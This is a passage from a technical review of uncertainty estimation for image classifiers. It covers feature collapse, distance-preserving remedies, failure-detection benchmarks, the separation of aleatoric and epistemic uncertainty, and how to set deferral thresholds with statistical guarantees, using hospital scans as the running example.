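DUQ is the method of van Amersfoort and colleagues. It adds the following penalty to the training loss, where K_c measures how close an input's features are to the centre of class *c*:

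λ × (‖gradient of Σ K_c with respect to x‖² − 1)²

The penalty is zero when the gradient has length 1, so it discourages outputs that change too little or too much. Van Amersfoort and colleagues admit that they cannot fully explain why this works, because collapse remains mathematically possible. In their two-variable example, the summed output equals x₁ near the training data. Its gradient is (1, 0), which has length 1, so the penalty is zero even though the network ignores x₂.

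SNGP, the method of Liu and colleagues, multiplies the features by a fixed random matrix, adds random offsets and takes cosines. A weighted sum of enough cosines approximates a Gaussian process with a Gaussian kernel, and the output layer can use the Laplace approximation. *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) gives the resulting variance as φᵀ(ΨᵀΨ + I)⁻¹φ, where φ is the vector of cosines for the new input and Ψ the table of cosines for the training data. This is the regression variance with λ and σ² equal to 1, so it shrinks as training data accumulate, even in regions without any nearby. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning* illustrates this with a one-dimensional problem with a gap in the training data. SNGP's uncertainty in the gap was wide with 1,000 examples, but with a million it was no wider there than at the training data.

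DUE avoids this shrinkage by keeping the Gaussian kernel and summarizing the training set with a few feature vectors whose positions it learns. Ten vectors were enough for CIFAR-10, and the model ran only 3% slower than an ordinary classifier.

The paper on DUE also explains why attaching a Gaussian process to an unconstrained network can make collapse worse. Training the two together favors a small determinant of the kernel matrix, which holds the similarities between training examples. For two examples with similarity *k*, the determinant without noise is 1 − k², which approaches zero as their features become identical. Training can therefore improve its objective by making features more similar.

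DDU goes back to an ordinary output layer. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, argue that once the features preserve distance, a simple density fitted to them after training is enough to detect unfamiliar inputs. MIR, the reconstruction method, constrains the features differently, by training a second network to rebuild the input from them. This penalizes the loss of any information needed for the reconstruction.

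All five need access to training. DDU and MIR fit a density after training, which anyone with a frozen network can do, but the constrained training is supposed to make that density informative.

### How the remedies performed

The papers that proposed the remedies reported good results. The DUE paper compared two ways of attaching a Gaussian process to a network trained on CIFAR-10, each with and without the distance constraint. Adding the constraint raised the AUROC for detecting house numbers from 0.498 to 0.959 in one version and from 0.876 to 0.958 in the other. However, the constrained and unconstrained networks also had different architectures, so the constraint may not explain all of the improvement. Mukhoti and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.979 on house numbers for DDU, compared with 0.944 for ordinary softmax and 0.977 for an ensemble of five networks. On CIFAR-100, which is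 harder to distinguish from CIFAR-10, the figures were 0.913, 0.894 and 0.921.

In independent tests reported in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022) confirmed that methods such as SNGP, DUQ and DDU were competitive at detecting unfamiliar images, but found that most were poor at identifying the model's mistakes when images were blurred or noisy. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the AUROC for detecting errors was 0.782 for ordinary softmax entropy, 0.833 for SNGP, 0.773 for DUQ and 0.673 for DDU. In a driving simulator with changing light and rain, DDU scored 0.467, worse than chance. They concluded that only SNGP consistently improved on softmax, though the two were practically level in the simulator.

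Postels and colleagues also varied the strength of the constraint. If these scores worked because the network preserved distances, a stronger constraint should have improved them. The scores clearly improved only for MIR, which does not constrain distances. They suspect that the methods suffer because they rely on ordinary distances between pixel values, which mean little for images.

Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023), in *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, found that the distance constraint reduced collapse, but that most of the reduction came from the residual connections, which many standard networks already have. The constraint helped detection on simple tasks such as handwritten digits, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-100 or on images of tissue samples. It also made predictions worse when the appearance of familiar classes changed.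 For example, a network trained on plain digits did worse on coloured digits if the constraint had forced it to represent colour.

They found that reconstruction worked less well, with some features still collapsing completely. This is less surprising given that a reconstruction loss averages over the training images, so it does not push the network to preserve a property that hardly varies among them or contributes little to the pixel error.

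Recent publications disagree about how well the remedies work. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, a survey from July 2026, describes SNGP as one of the strongest single-network methods and as matching deep ensembles at detecting unfamiliar inputs. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (November 2026) published a benchmark that contradicts this. The next table gives the benchmark's AUROCs for unfamiliar images that resemble the training data ("near") and ones that don't ("far").

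| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.872 | 0.912 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| DUQ | 0.857 | 0.902 | not reported | not reported |
| SNGP | 0.847 | 0.884 | 0.752 | 0.767 |
| DDU | 0.899 | 0.935 | 0.681 | 0.798 |
| Ten linear heads on one network | 0.502 | 0.498 | 0.681 | 0.733 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.901 | 0.928 | 0.783 | 0.820 |

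SNGP did worse than the ordinary network in all four comparisons. DDU did well on CIFAR-10 but fell almost ten points behind on the ImageNet images that most resembled the training data, where collapse is the greatest danger. The last-layer ensemble was no better than chance on CIFAR-10, as one would expect if its linear heads had converged to nearly the same weights.

The ImageNet results may slightly understate how well the remedies work. Hofman and colleagues started from a network with standard ImageNet weights and trained it for only 20 more epochs, or passes through the data. Ordinary training had already shaped the features, and adding a constraint that late may not restore what the features had lost. Hofman and colleagues also set SNGP's limit on stretching at 6, but the argument for a minimum distance between features fails for any limit above 1. The results are still relevant to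 someone who wants to adapt an existing model with little extra training, because that person would be in much the same position.

Li and colleagues tested two remedies that use examples of unfamiliar inputs in training instead of constraining distance. The first, outlier exposure, trains the network to be uncertain on a collection of outside images. On CIFAR-10, it improved detection of most unfamiliar image collections, but not handwritten digits. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% when familiar classes changed in appearance. The second remedy adds a class for "anything else". They trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network put bottles and cans in that class, but often failed to put hamsters and mice there, which look more like porcupines than like cups.

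### Reading more than the last layer

Someone with a frozen network can still use its earlier layers, which may retain information that the last layer has lost. In the two-variable example, suppose an early layer keeps both x₁ and x₂ and the last layer keeps only x₁. For the input (1, 1000), the squared Mahalanobis distance from the training average is 1 in the last layer and about a million in the early one. The network already computes the early layer's values, so using them adds little computation, although the result is no longer strictly a last-layer score.

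Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, combined features from an early layer, which mostly reflect texture, with features from a late layer, which mostly reflect the kind of object, in a network trained on CIFAR-10. A small additional network turned the Mahalanobis distance and two other measures into a final score. The score's AUROC averaged 0.948 over three sets of unfamiliar images, compared with 0.883 for a deep ensemble.

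That comparison favours the method, because Ray trained the additional network partly on 5,000 photographs of house numbers, and other house numbers made up one of the three test sets. The ensemble had no such training. Ray's comparison of two versions of the method is more informative. Adding a loss that pulls each class's features towards their centre made the classifier more accurate but reduced the AUROC from 0.948 to 0.937. The drop is small and comes from a single small study, but it is consistent with the idea that training for accuracy can discard information needed to detect unfamiliar inputs.

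Kumar, Poggi and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features*, leave the image encoder entirely unchanged. Their epistemic score combines three measures:

- how well nearby stored examples surround the new input in feature space;
- how many directions those neighbours spread out in;
- how sharply the features change direction from one layer to the next.

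They used the score to decide when a system that tracks pedestrians in video should switch to a larger model. This cut computation by about 60% with little loss of accuracy. The system is a working example of deferral without retraining, but it does not show whether the score detects kinds of objects the encoder never learned to distinguish.

The first measure may even fail on the most unfamiliar inputs. It adds up a pull from each neighbour, which weakens with distance *d* in proportion to exp(−d/τ)/d², and a large total counts as a sign of poor support. With τ = 1, ten neighbours in the same direction give a total of about 3.7 at a distance of 1, but about 0.000005 at a distance of 10. The published formula therefore rates an input far from everything as well supported, and the other two measures have to compensate.

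Computing the uncertainty score from earlier layers can also cause false alarms. If x₂ is something irrelevant to the task, such as the temperature of a distant planet, a score that is sensitive to x₂ will send harmless cases to review when that temperature is unusual.

### Whether broad pretraining is enough

Charpentier and colleagues offer some support for the reply that broad pretraining makes feature collapse rarer. They trained DUE on CIFAR-100. Its average AUROC over five unfamiliar datasets was 0.80 without pretraining, 0.82 after pretraining on CIFAR-100 itself, and 0.90 after pretraining on ImageNet.

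Li and colleagues also found that scale helps, but slowly. Even with their largest encoder, the giant version of DINOv2, which learned from internet-scale image data without labels, the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD was over 5%. This figure is an average. An error of 5%, or an AUROC of 0.95, could mean that a tenth of the unfamiliar images were completely indistinguishable from familiar ones and the oracle ranked the rest perfectly, or that all the images overlapped slightly. The first possibility is much worse for a safety-critical system, because no threshold would catch that tenth without also deferring a large share of familiar cases.

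The scores people use in practice do far worse than the oracle. Li and colleagues set a threshold on the highest softmax probability so that each model accepted 95% of familiar images, then measured the share of ImageNet-OOD images it also accepted. The share was 77% for an older convolutional network, 70% for a large recent one, and 69% for a version of CLIP, a model that learns from images paired with captions. For the giant DINOv2 it was 56%, and using the highest logit instead lowered this to 45%. A standard score can therefore accept nearly half of the unfamiliar images even when the features contain most of the information needed to identify them.

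Some of the benefit of pretraining may also come from the "unfamiliar" images being in the pretraining data. Li and colleagues compared 54 models and found that detection of ImageNet-OOD images improved sharply among the best ones, although their accuracy hardly changed. Those models had been pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the ImageNet-OOD images come, so their features could separate classes that the models had already learned.

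Broad pretraining should help the network distinguish an abscess from a tumour if the pretraining images included abscesses, or scans whose labels depended on similar details. An encoder trained mostly on everyday photographs may not have learned to represent that difference, however many photographs were used. A hospital can test this by collecting a few dozen scans of conditions missing from the training data and checking how close their features are to those of ordinary scans, but the test covers only the conditions that somebody thinks to include.

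## Whether high scores mark the model's errors

A score that identified every unfamiliar input could still be a poor trigger for deferral, because a model can be wrong about familiar inputs and right about unfamiliar ones.

### Four kinds of case

Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 cases in the running example come from a new scanner, so their features look unfamiliar, and the model's 500 errors fall as follows.

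| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar scans | 8,700 | 300 |
| Unfamiliar scans | 800 | 200 |

A perfect epistemic score would rank every scan in the bottom row above every scan in the top row. With 1,000 reviews, the system would defer exactly the scans from the new scanner. This would catch 200 errors, and the other 800 reviews would go to answers that were already right. The 300 errors among the familiar scans would go unreviewed, for a selective risk of 3.3%. The imperfect score from earlier in the running example caught 300 errors with the same number of reviews.

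The result is different if the unfamiliar inputs belong to new classes. If all 1,000 unfamiliar scans showed abscesses, which are not on the classifier's list, the classifier would get every one wrong. Each of the 1,000 reviews chosen by the perfect epistemic score would then catch an error, and no other score could catch more with the same number of reviews. The score's usefulness therefore depends on how many unfamiliar inputs the system receives and how often the model gets them wrong, which the operator has to find out separately.

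Softmax confidence can flag errors on familiar but ambiguous inputs. Neither softmax confidence nor an epistemic score flags errors that occur because the model learned a wrong rule from plenty of data, as might happen if annotators consistently mislabelled one kind of scan.

### Ambiguous inputs

Suppose the training data include 1,000 blurred scans, half of tumours and half of benign tissue, and the network gives all of them the features (1, 0). The output layer can do no better than assign each class 50%. With the Laplace approximation and λ = 1, each scan adds 0.25 to the curvature, so the variance of the logit at (1, 0) is 1/251, or about 0.004.

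A new blurred scan gets the same tiny variance, so ranking scans by epistemic score puts it near the back of the review queue, even though the model has a 50% chance of being wrong. Ranking by softmax confidence puts it at the front, because the model's confidence is only 50%. Training on another 10,000 blurred scans would lower the variance further without making the model more accurate.

Errors of this kind are common in practice. *GeoFlowVLM* (Nautiyal, Ju and colleagues, 2026) estimated how many different images a caption could plausibly describe, then checked how often CLIP, an image-and-text model, ranked the caption's own photograph first. CLIP did so for 59.8% of the most specific tenth of captions, but only 30.0% of the most ambiguous tenth.

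Plain softmax confidence is therefore likely to be the better trigger when inputs in deployment resemble the training data and most errors come from overlapping classes. It may also be better when only the appearance of familiar classes changes, if the model still gets most of them right. It works less well on inputs from new classes, to which a network can assign high confidence without justification.

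A reviewer may be unable to resolve an ambiguous case, but the model still shouldn't answer it. Softmax confidence could determine whether to defer, and an epistemic score could then help determine where to send the case. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues, 2024) suggests asking a person about a clear picture of an unfamiliar object, but taking a new picture if something hides the object.

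### Benchmarks of failure detection

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) compared scores from several research fields that had mostly tested their methods separately. It used six image datasets, including wildlife photographs and tissue images. It tested the scores on new images from the same source, corrupted images, unseen subclasses and entirely new classes. An unseen subclass might be an unfamiliar breed of ape, for a classifier that only has to tell apes from bears.

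Their main measure was the area under the risk-coverage curve, which is the selective risk averaged over all thresholds. Lower values are better. The next table gives this area for a vision transformer on CIFAR-100, with the highest softmax value and the Mahalanobis distance as scores.

| Test images | Softmax | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Same source | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Corrupted | 6.9% | 8.3% |
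| Unseen subclasses | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| New classes, from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| New classes, from TinyImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| New classes, house numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |

The Mahalanobis distance performed best only on tests with new classes, and not on all of those. These tests also favoured it somewhat, because Jaeger and colleagues left out familiar images that the model got wrong, which a detector of unfamiliar inputs tends to miss.

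No method from the literature beat a softmax baseline overall across the datasets and kinds of shift. Even on new classes, mutual information, which is supposed to measure epistemic uncertainty, had no advantage over expected entropy, which is supposed to measure aleatoric uncertainty.

Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding may have made softmax look worse than it is. When a network is very confident, ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can round the highest probability to exactly 1, so the score can no longer rank those cases. For the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, this happened to 82% of the images. Switching to 64-bit arithmetic raised the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.859 to 0.949 without changing the network. An operator should check for this rounding before buying or building a more elaborate score.

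A November 2026 benchmark by Hofman and colleagues largely confirms that the baseline is strong, but it also shows that some methods can beat it. On ImageNet, accuracy averaged over all rejection rates was 0.927 for the ordinary network, 0.917 for a variational last layer, 0.902 for ten linear heads on one network, and 0.935 for a deep ensemble. Jaeger and colleagues had not included deep ensembles.

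A Laplace approximation scored 0.916, below the ordinary network, even though it raised the AUROC for detecting very unfamiliar images from 0.779 to 0.821. On CIFAR-10, the ten linear heads were no better than chance at detecting unfamiliar images but scored 0.994 on selective prediction, slightly above the ordinary network's 0.993.

These reversals are partly due to the benchmark's design. Hofman and colleagues used epistemic uncertainty to detect unfamiliar images but total uncertainty, which includes the aleatoric part, to decide which cases to reject. The right images could therefore be rejected because the ten heads' average prediction was uncertain, even if the disagreement among the heads was uninformative. The benchmark doesn't show how well a purely epistemic score would trigger deferral.

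### Better detectors that are worse triggers

*Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection* (Wong, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) directly tested whether the best detectors of unfamiliar fetal ultrasound images also make the best triggers for deferral. The aim was to decide when to trust a classifier that names the part of the fetus in an image (abdomen, brain, femur or thorax). The study trained networks for that task and, on the same images, for three others: naming the scanner, naming the type of image and predicting the mother's body-mass group. Eight uncertainty methods and five random seeds for each task gave 160 networks.

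Some of the unfamiliar images came from another site, and others came from less advanced scanners in Africa. For almost every uncertainty method, the networks trained to name the scanner detected these images best. This makes sense because naming a scanner requires attention to texture and noise. When the unfamiliar images showed other body parts, the body-part networks did far better than the scanner networks on one collection and slightly worse on the other.

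Wong and colleagues then used each network's score to decide when the body-part classifier should abstain. The scanner networks generally did worse at this than the body-part networks, even on the images from other sites that they had detected so well. A scanner network may well give a high score to a clear image of a femur from an unknown scanner, although the body-part classifier gets it right, and may give a low score to an ambiguous image from a known scanner.

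The scores in this study came from different networks, so it doesn't compare two last-layer scores on the same features. *GeoFlowVLM* comes closer to that. Nautiyal and colleagues left two image-and-text models, CLIP and SigLIP, unchanged and trained an additional model on their frozen output vectors to estimate how common each combination of image and text is. To classify an image, the frozen model picks the class whose text vector is most similar to the image's vector. The score for that answer is

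−log p(image) − log p(predicted class | image)

The first term is high when the image is unusual, and the second is high when images like it rarely appear with the predicted class. An earlier method, REPVLM, instead uses −log p(image) − log p(predicted class), so it measures whether the image and the class are each common but not whether they often occur together.

Nautiyal and colleagues rejected the 90% of images with the highest scores and measured accuracy on the rest. Accuracy was higher with their score than with REPVLM in all ten combinations of dataset and model, by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points. REPVLM was better at detecting unfamiliar images in most comparisons. On ImageNet with CLIP, for instance, REPVLM had the higher AUROC (0.722 against 0.704) but the lower accuracy after rejection (82.3% against 83.9%).

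This comparison slightly overstates the reversal, because the detection test used only the image term of each score, which measures how unfamiliar the image is. A timing test on a single trained model isolates the effect of the second term, which measures how well the predicted class fits the image. Adding this term raised accuracy after rejection on ImageNet from 81.4% to 83.6%, so it helped to find errors that the image term had missed.

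A 90% rejection rate is far higher than most operators could accept. Nautiyal and colleagues show that their epistemic score improves on an earlier one, but they did not compare it with the plain softmax confidence that the frozen model already provides, so their results give no reason to prefer their score to softmax.

### Whether the two uncertainties can be separated

A system can use one score to decide whether to defer and another to decide where to send the case only if the two scores measure different things. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested 18 methods on ImageNet. Twelve provide both an epistemic and an aleatoric estimate, usually by splitting the entropy of the average prediction into disagreement between predictions (epistemic) and their average entropy (aleatoric). For all twelve, the rank correlation between the two estimates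 was at least 0.78, so images that scored high on one usually scored high on the other.

The Mahalanobis distance was an exception. It did not correlate with how much human annotators disagreed about an image, and it was the best of the methods at telling mildly corrupted images from clean ones. But it was the only method tuned on that level of corruption, and its lead vanished at the next level. It also could not separate right answers from wrong ones on ordinary ImageNet images. The network still classified more than half of the mildly corrupted images correctly, so if a system had deferred all of them, most of those reviews would have been unnecessary.

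Most of the other methods, including last-layer Laplace, came within 0.014 of ordinary softmax in AUROC for detecting errors, although last-layer Laplace greatly reduced the calibration error. The methods often ranked differently on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet, with a rank correlation of 0.5 or less for nine of the thirteen tasks. Results on small images are therefore weak evidence of how the methods compare on large ones.

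de Jong and colleagues reply that a high correlation does not prove that separation has failed. If rare scans also tend to be blurred, then accurate estimates of the two uncertainties must rise and fall together. This is correct, but Mucsányi and colleagues had partly allowed for it. They estimated that the data themselves could account for a correlation of at most 0.45, well below 0.78. That estimate relies on disagreement among a few annotators, which is a noisy measure, so the true figure could be higher.

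De Jong and colleagues argue that a better test is to change one kind of uncertainty and check whether the estimate of the other stays the same. They varied epistemic uncertainty by training networks on 1% to 100% of the data, and aleatoric uncertainty by shuffling 0% to 100% of the labels. The epistemic estimates generally responded as they should to the amount of data, at least with the entropy split. The aleatoric estimates should have stayed level but usually rose as data were added. An ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet isolated epistemic uncertainty well, but not aleatoric uncertainty.

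The entropy split also limits how high the epistemic value can be. The aleatoric and epistemic values add up to the total entropy, which cannot exceed 1 bit for two classes. An input with an aleatoric value of 1 bit must therefore have an epistemic value of zero, however unfamiliar it is.

### Label noise and frozen features

Separation may be harder when the earlier layers are frozen. In *Not Just How Much, But Where*, Toure and Stephens (2026) replaced between 10% and 50% of the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones, which adds aleatoric uncertainty but leaves the images as familiar as before. They compared a small Bayesian network trained end to end with a Bayesian output layer on a frozen ResNet, which the paper describes as a ResNet-50 in one place and a ResNet-18 in another.

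They divided the percentage change in the epistemic score by the percentage change in the aleatoric score and reported the absolute value. Zero would mean that label noise had no effect on the epistemic score. With mutual information as the epistemic score, the ratio was never above 0.04 for the network trained end to end. For the frozen network, it was 1.83 at 10% noise and 0.74 at 50%, so the epistemic score was about as sensitive to label noise as the aleatoric score, which is supposed to measure it.

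Toure and Stephens blame the frozen features, which were not trained to support good variance estimates. That is plausible, but the two networks also had different architectures, so freezing may not be the whole explanation. Toure and Stephens also averaged over all test images, so the experiment did not show whether the noise changed the order of the cases.

How a score responds to noise depends on its formula as well as on the features. For the earlier 99 training examples at (1, 0), with λ = 1, the model's probability *p* for their shared label is 0.966 if all the labels agree, and drops to about 0.785 if 20 are flipped. Common scores can be computed from *p* and the logit variance *v*. The variance of the probability is roughly (p(1 − p))²v, and the mutual information is roughly p(1 − p)v/2, by an approximation that Toure and Stephens derive.

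| Score at (1, 0) | Clean labels | 20 of 99 flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the logit | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Variance of the probability | 0.00025 | 0.0016 |
| Mutual information, in nats | 0.0039 | 0.0048 |

Noise cuts the first score to a quarter of its value, multiplies the second by about six and raises the third by about 25%. All three are called epistemic uncertainty and come from the same distribution over the weights.

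Some sensitivity to noise helps a score find errors, because the model makes its mistakes in noisy regions. This probably helps explain why last-layer scores detected errors well in experiments by Wilson and colleagues, who used the variance of the highest class probability as the score. An operator who used the variance of the logit instead could get a very different ranking of inputs.

### When some errors are worse than others

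Toure and Stephens also report a case in which epistemic scores clearly beat softmax confidence. They trained a network to grade diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs and counted only the error of calling a severe case mild or healthy. With the system answering 80% of cases, deferring on low softmax confidence left it missing 43.9% of the severe cases it answered, compared with 33.9% when deferring on mutual information. A score aimed at the severe grades reduced this to 30.2%. That score divides the variance of the predicted probability for each severe grade by twice the average probability and uses the larger of the two results.

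Suppose two photographs both get an average probability of 5% for a severe grade. For the first, every sampled set of weights gives 5%, so the score is zero. For the second, half the samples give 0% and half give 10%, so the variance is 0.0025 and the score is 0.025. Softmax confidence could be 95% for both, but deferral based on the score would send only the second to a doctor.

The network was Bayesian throughout, so this is not direct evidence about frozen features. The comparison also left out an obvious alternative, which is to defer whenever the average probability of a severe grade exceeds a low threshold. Softmax confidence does not distinguish severe errors from mild ones, so part of the improvement may come from accounting for severity rather than from measuring epistemic uncertainty. But mutual information does not depend on which grades are severe either, and it still did much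 better than softmax confidence.

### Choosing a metric

Which of two scores looks better can depend on the metric. For example, with the 10,000 cases from the start of this section, score A is the perfect detector of unfamiliar scans, and score B is a confidence score. Score B's top 1,000 cases include 250 of the errors on familiar scans and 150 of the errors on unfamiliar ones. The rest are correct answers, 450 on familiar scans and 150 on unfamiliar ones. Under each score, the top 1,000 cases are tied with one another, and so are the remaining 9,000.

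| Metric | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC for unfamiliar scans | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Errors caught in 1,000 reviews | 200 | 400 |
| Selective risk at 90% coverage | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Selective risk averaged over all coverages | 3.4% | 1.3% |

The first row concerns a different question from the other three. Wong and colleagues suggest choosing a score by how well it detects unfamiliar inputs when the purpose is to notice that the data have changed and the model needs retraining. For referring individual cases to clinicians, they recommend judging a score by how well it identifies cases on which the model should abstain.

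Calibration error can't settle the choice by itself either, since last-layer Laplace improved calibration on ImageNet without ranking errors any better.

When an operator can review only a fixed number of cases, the most direct measure of an uncertainty score is how many errors those reviews catch. The area under the risk-coverage curve is useful when that number hasn't been set, but it averages over coverages the system may never use. For example, a hospital that can review a tenth of its scans doesn't benefit from a score that performs well only when the system defers nine tenths.

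Comparing methods by how many errors their scores catch is fair only if the methods give the same answers, which is usually the case when the scores are added to a frozen network. Suppose one system makes 500 errors and its score catches 300, while another makes 300 and its score catches 150. The second score misses a larger share of the errors, but its system lets through 150 errors instead of 200. Jaeger and colleagues found a similar tradeoff on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. ConfidNet ranked errors better than Monte Carlo dropout did, but dropout made the classifier more accurate and gave a lower average selective risk.

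The test cases also have to include unfamiliar inputs in roughly the proportion the system will encounter in use. Detection benchmarks often use equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images, a mix few hospitals would see. If 100 of the 10,000 scans came from the new scanner and the model got 20 of them wrong, reviewing scans in order of Score A would catch those 20 errors in the first 100 reviews, but the score would give no basis for choosing the other 900.

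## Whether a threshold holds on new data

After choosing a score, an operator still has to choose the threshold at which the system defers. The hospital in the running example chose 0.25 using scans with known diagnoses. Statistical theory can guarantee an error rate for such a threshold if new scans come from the same source as the old ones.

### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

The operator needs labelled cases that played no part in training the network or fitting the score. For a candidate threshold, the operator counts the held-out cases that the system would answer, *n*, and the wrong answers among them, *k*. The observed selective risk is k/n, but the true risk could be higher, because the sample may have been lucky. An upper bound allows for this:

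upper bound = the largest *r* for which a model with error rate *r* would have at least a 5% chance of making *k* or fewer errors in *n* answers

The operator can use the threshold if the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on its risk is below the target. Rabanser and Papernot include this bound in a checklist for setting conservative thresholds. Geifman and El-Yaniv also rely on an upper bound on selective risk that holds with a stated probability. If many hospitals each tested one threshold with a 95% bound, at most about one in twenty would approve a threshold whose true risk exceeded the target.

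The more thresholds a hospital tests on the same cases, the more likely it is that a threshold that is too loose will pass by chance. If it tests ten, it can allow each test a 0.5% chance of this error instead of 5%, which keeps the total chance at or below 5% but requires more data. It can also fix the order of the tests in advance, start with a strict threshold, loosen it until one fails, and keep the last one that passed. Each test can then allow a 5% chance of error, because the hospital makes an error only if the first threshold that is too loose passes.

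Conformal risk control is a related method that gives a weaker guarantee and needs less data. It counts a loss of 1 when the system answers and is wrong, and 0 otherwise. The operator takes the loosest threshold that satisfies

(wrong answers + 1) / (held-out cases + 1) ≤ target

where the held-out cases include the deferred ones. The added 1 in the numerator treats the next case as if it were an error. The method then guarantees that the chance of answering the next case wrongly is at most the target. However, this chance is an average over all the held-out samples the operator might have drawn, so an individual hospital with an unlucky sample can end up well above it.

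### How many cases a target needs

If the system makes no errors in *n* answers, the 95% upper bound *r* on its error rate solves (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05. This bound is about 3/n, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. A target of 0.1% needs about 3,000 answers without an error, and a target of 1 in 100,000 needs about 300,000. If the system answers 90% of cases, about 3,300 cases must be labelled to get 3,000 answers. A hospital that allows each of ten thresholds a 0.5% chance of being wrong needs about 5,300 error-free answers to meet the 0.1% target.

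Each error the system makes raises the requirement for the 0.1% target.

| Errors in the held-out answers | Answers needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10,500 |
| 10 | 17,000 |

In the running example, one score left nine errors in 9,000 answers, or exactly 0.1%. This does not establish that the true risk is 0.1%, because the upper bound on that risk is 0.17%. The system could make at most three errors and still pass. Conformal risk control would allow all nine errors, since (9 + 1)/10,001 is just under 0.1%.

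The choice of bound matters a great deal when errors are rare. Rabanser and Papernot's analysis uses a general-purpose bound whose margin shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. After 3,000 answers without an error, Hoeffding's inequality, on which the bound is based, only establishes that the risk is below 2.2%. Establishing a risk below 0.1% this way would take about 1.5 million error-free cases.

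Coverage is uncertain too. Rabanser and Papernot note that if the operator uses *m* held-out cases to pick a threshold for coverage *c*, the coverage in use will typically miss *c* by about √(c(1 − c)/m). With 500 cases and a target of 90%, that is 1.3 percentage points. A hospital expecting 1,000 deferrals in 10,000 scans should therefore plan for about 730 to 1,270, which allows for a miss twice the typical size. With 10,000 held-out cases, the typical miss falls to 0.3 points.

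### Subgroups and the assumption of a common source

These guarantees apply to the average risk over all answered cases. Suppose 98% of the answered scans come from an old scanner, where the model's selective risk is 0.05%, and 2% come from a new one, where it is 2.5%. The overall risk is 0.099%, which meets the system's 0.1% target, but the risk for patients on the new scanner is 25 times the target.

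A test on 3,000 answers would include only about 60 from the new scanner, with a 22% chance of no errors among them. Even if there were none, the upper bound on that scanner's error rate would be about 5%. Showing that each scanner meets the target takes 3,000 error-free answers from each. Collecting them in the usual proportions would take 150,000 answers in total, so in practice the hospital would have to collect extra cases from the new scanner.

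Rabanser and Papernot warn that selective classifiers may also defer disproportionately often on some groups. They advise operators to report performance separately for each group and to document what happens to deferred cases.

*Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) notes that most earlier selective classification methods, like these guarantees, assume that new cases come from the same source as the old ones, although in practice data can come from anywhere. The assumption also fails if somebody deliberately chooses inputs for which the model has low estimated uncertainty. Rabanser warns that adversaries can manipulate uncertainty signals to hide errors.

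### Reweighting the old cases

A guarantee can sometimes survive a known change in the mix of cases. Suppose that the new scanner's share of answered scans rises from 2% to 20%, while the model's risk on each scanner stays the same. The overall risk rises from 0.099% to 0.54%. The hospital can calculate this from its old cases by weighting each by how much more common its kind has become:

weight = share among new cases / share among old cases

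Scans from the new scanner get a weight of 0.20/0.02 = 10, and the others get 0.80/0.98 = 0.82. The weighted error rate then estimates the new risk, but it is noisier because it depends heavily on a few cases. The effective sample size, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, falls from 3,000 old answers to about 1,100.

Reweighting requires every kind of new case to occur among the old ones. If the held-out scans contain no abscesses, no weight can make up for that. Reweighting also requires the chance of an error on any given kind of input to stay the same. If the new scanner's images have become blurrier since the test, the old error rate no longer applies.

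The weights are easy to compute when the operator knows what has changed. Otherwise the operator has to estimate them. Rabanser and Papernot suggest kernel mean matching, which chooses weights that make the old inputs resemble the new ones on average. With a frozen network, the operator would naturally compare feature vectors. But feature collapse is again a problem, because an abscess scan with the same features as a benign scan gets the benign scan's weight and low error rate.

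### How a shift moves the score

A change in the data can move every score without making any case harder or easier. The variance from Bayesian regression, φᵀSφ, grows with the square of the length of the feature vector φ. Suppose a hospital sends every scan with a variance above 0.25 to a radiologist, and a new scanner produces darker images, which shorten every feature vector by 20%. All the variances then fall by 36%, so a scan that would have scored 0.31 scores 0.20 and no radiologist reviews it. If the images are instead brighter and the vectors 20% longer, the variances rise by 44%, and every scan that used to score above 0.17 goes to a radiologist.

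In this example, the order of the scans has not changed, so a hospital that deferred the highest-scoring tenth of each day's scans, rather than all those above 0.25, would have been unaffected. That rule also limits how many cases the radiologists receive, but it does not control the risk. If a faulty detector ruins every scan on a given day, the system still answers 90% of them.

Usually a shift changes the order as well. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared several uncertainty methods on increasingly shifted data. They distorted photographs in 16 ways at five strengths, and also tested newsgroup messages and records of clicks on advertisements. With every method, the uncertainty estimates got worse as the shift grew. Good results on ordinary test data usually did not carry over to shifted data. Deep ensembles performed best under shift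 on most measures, and an ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit.

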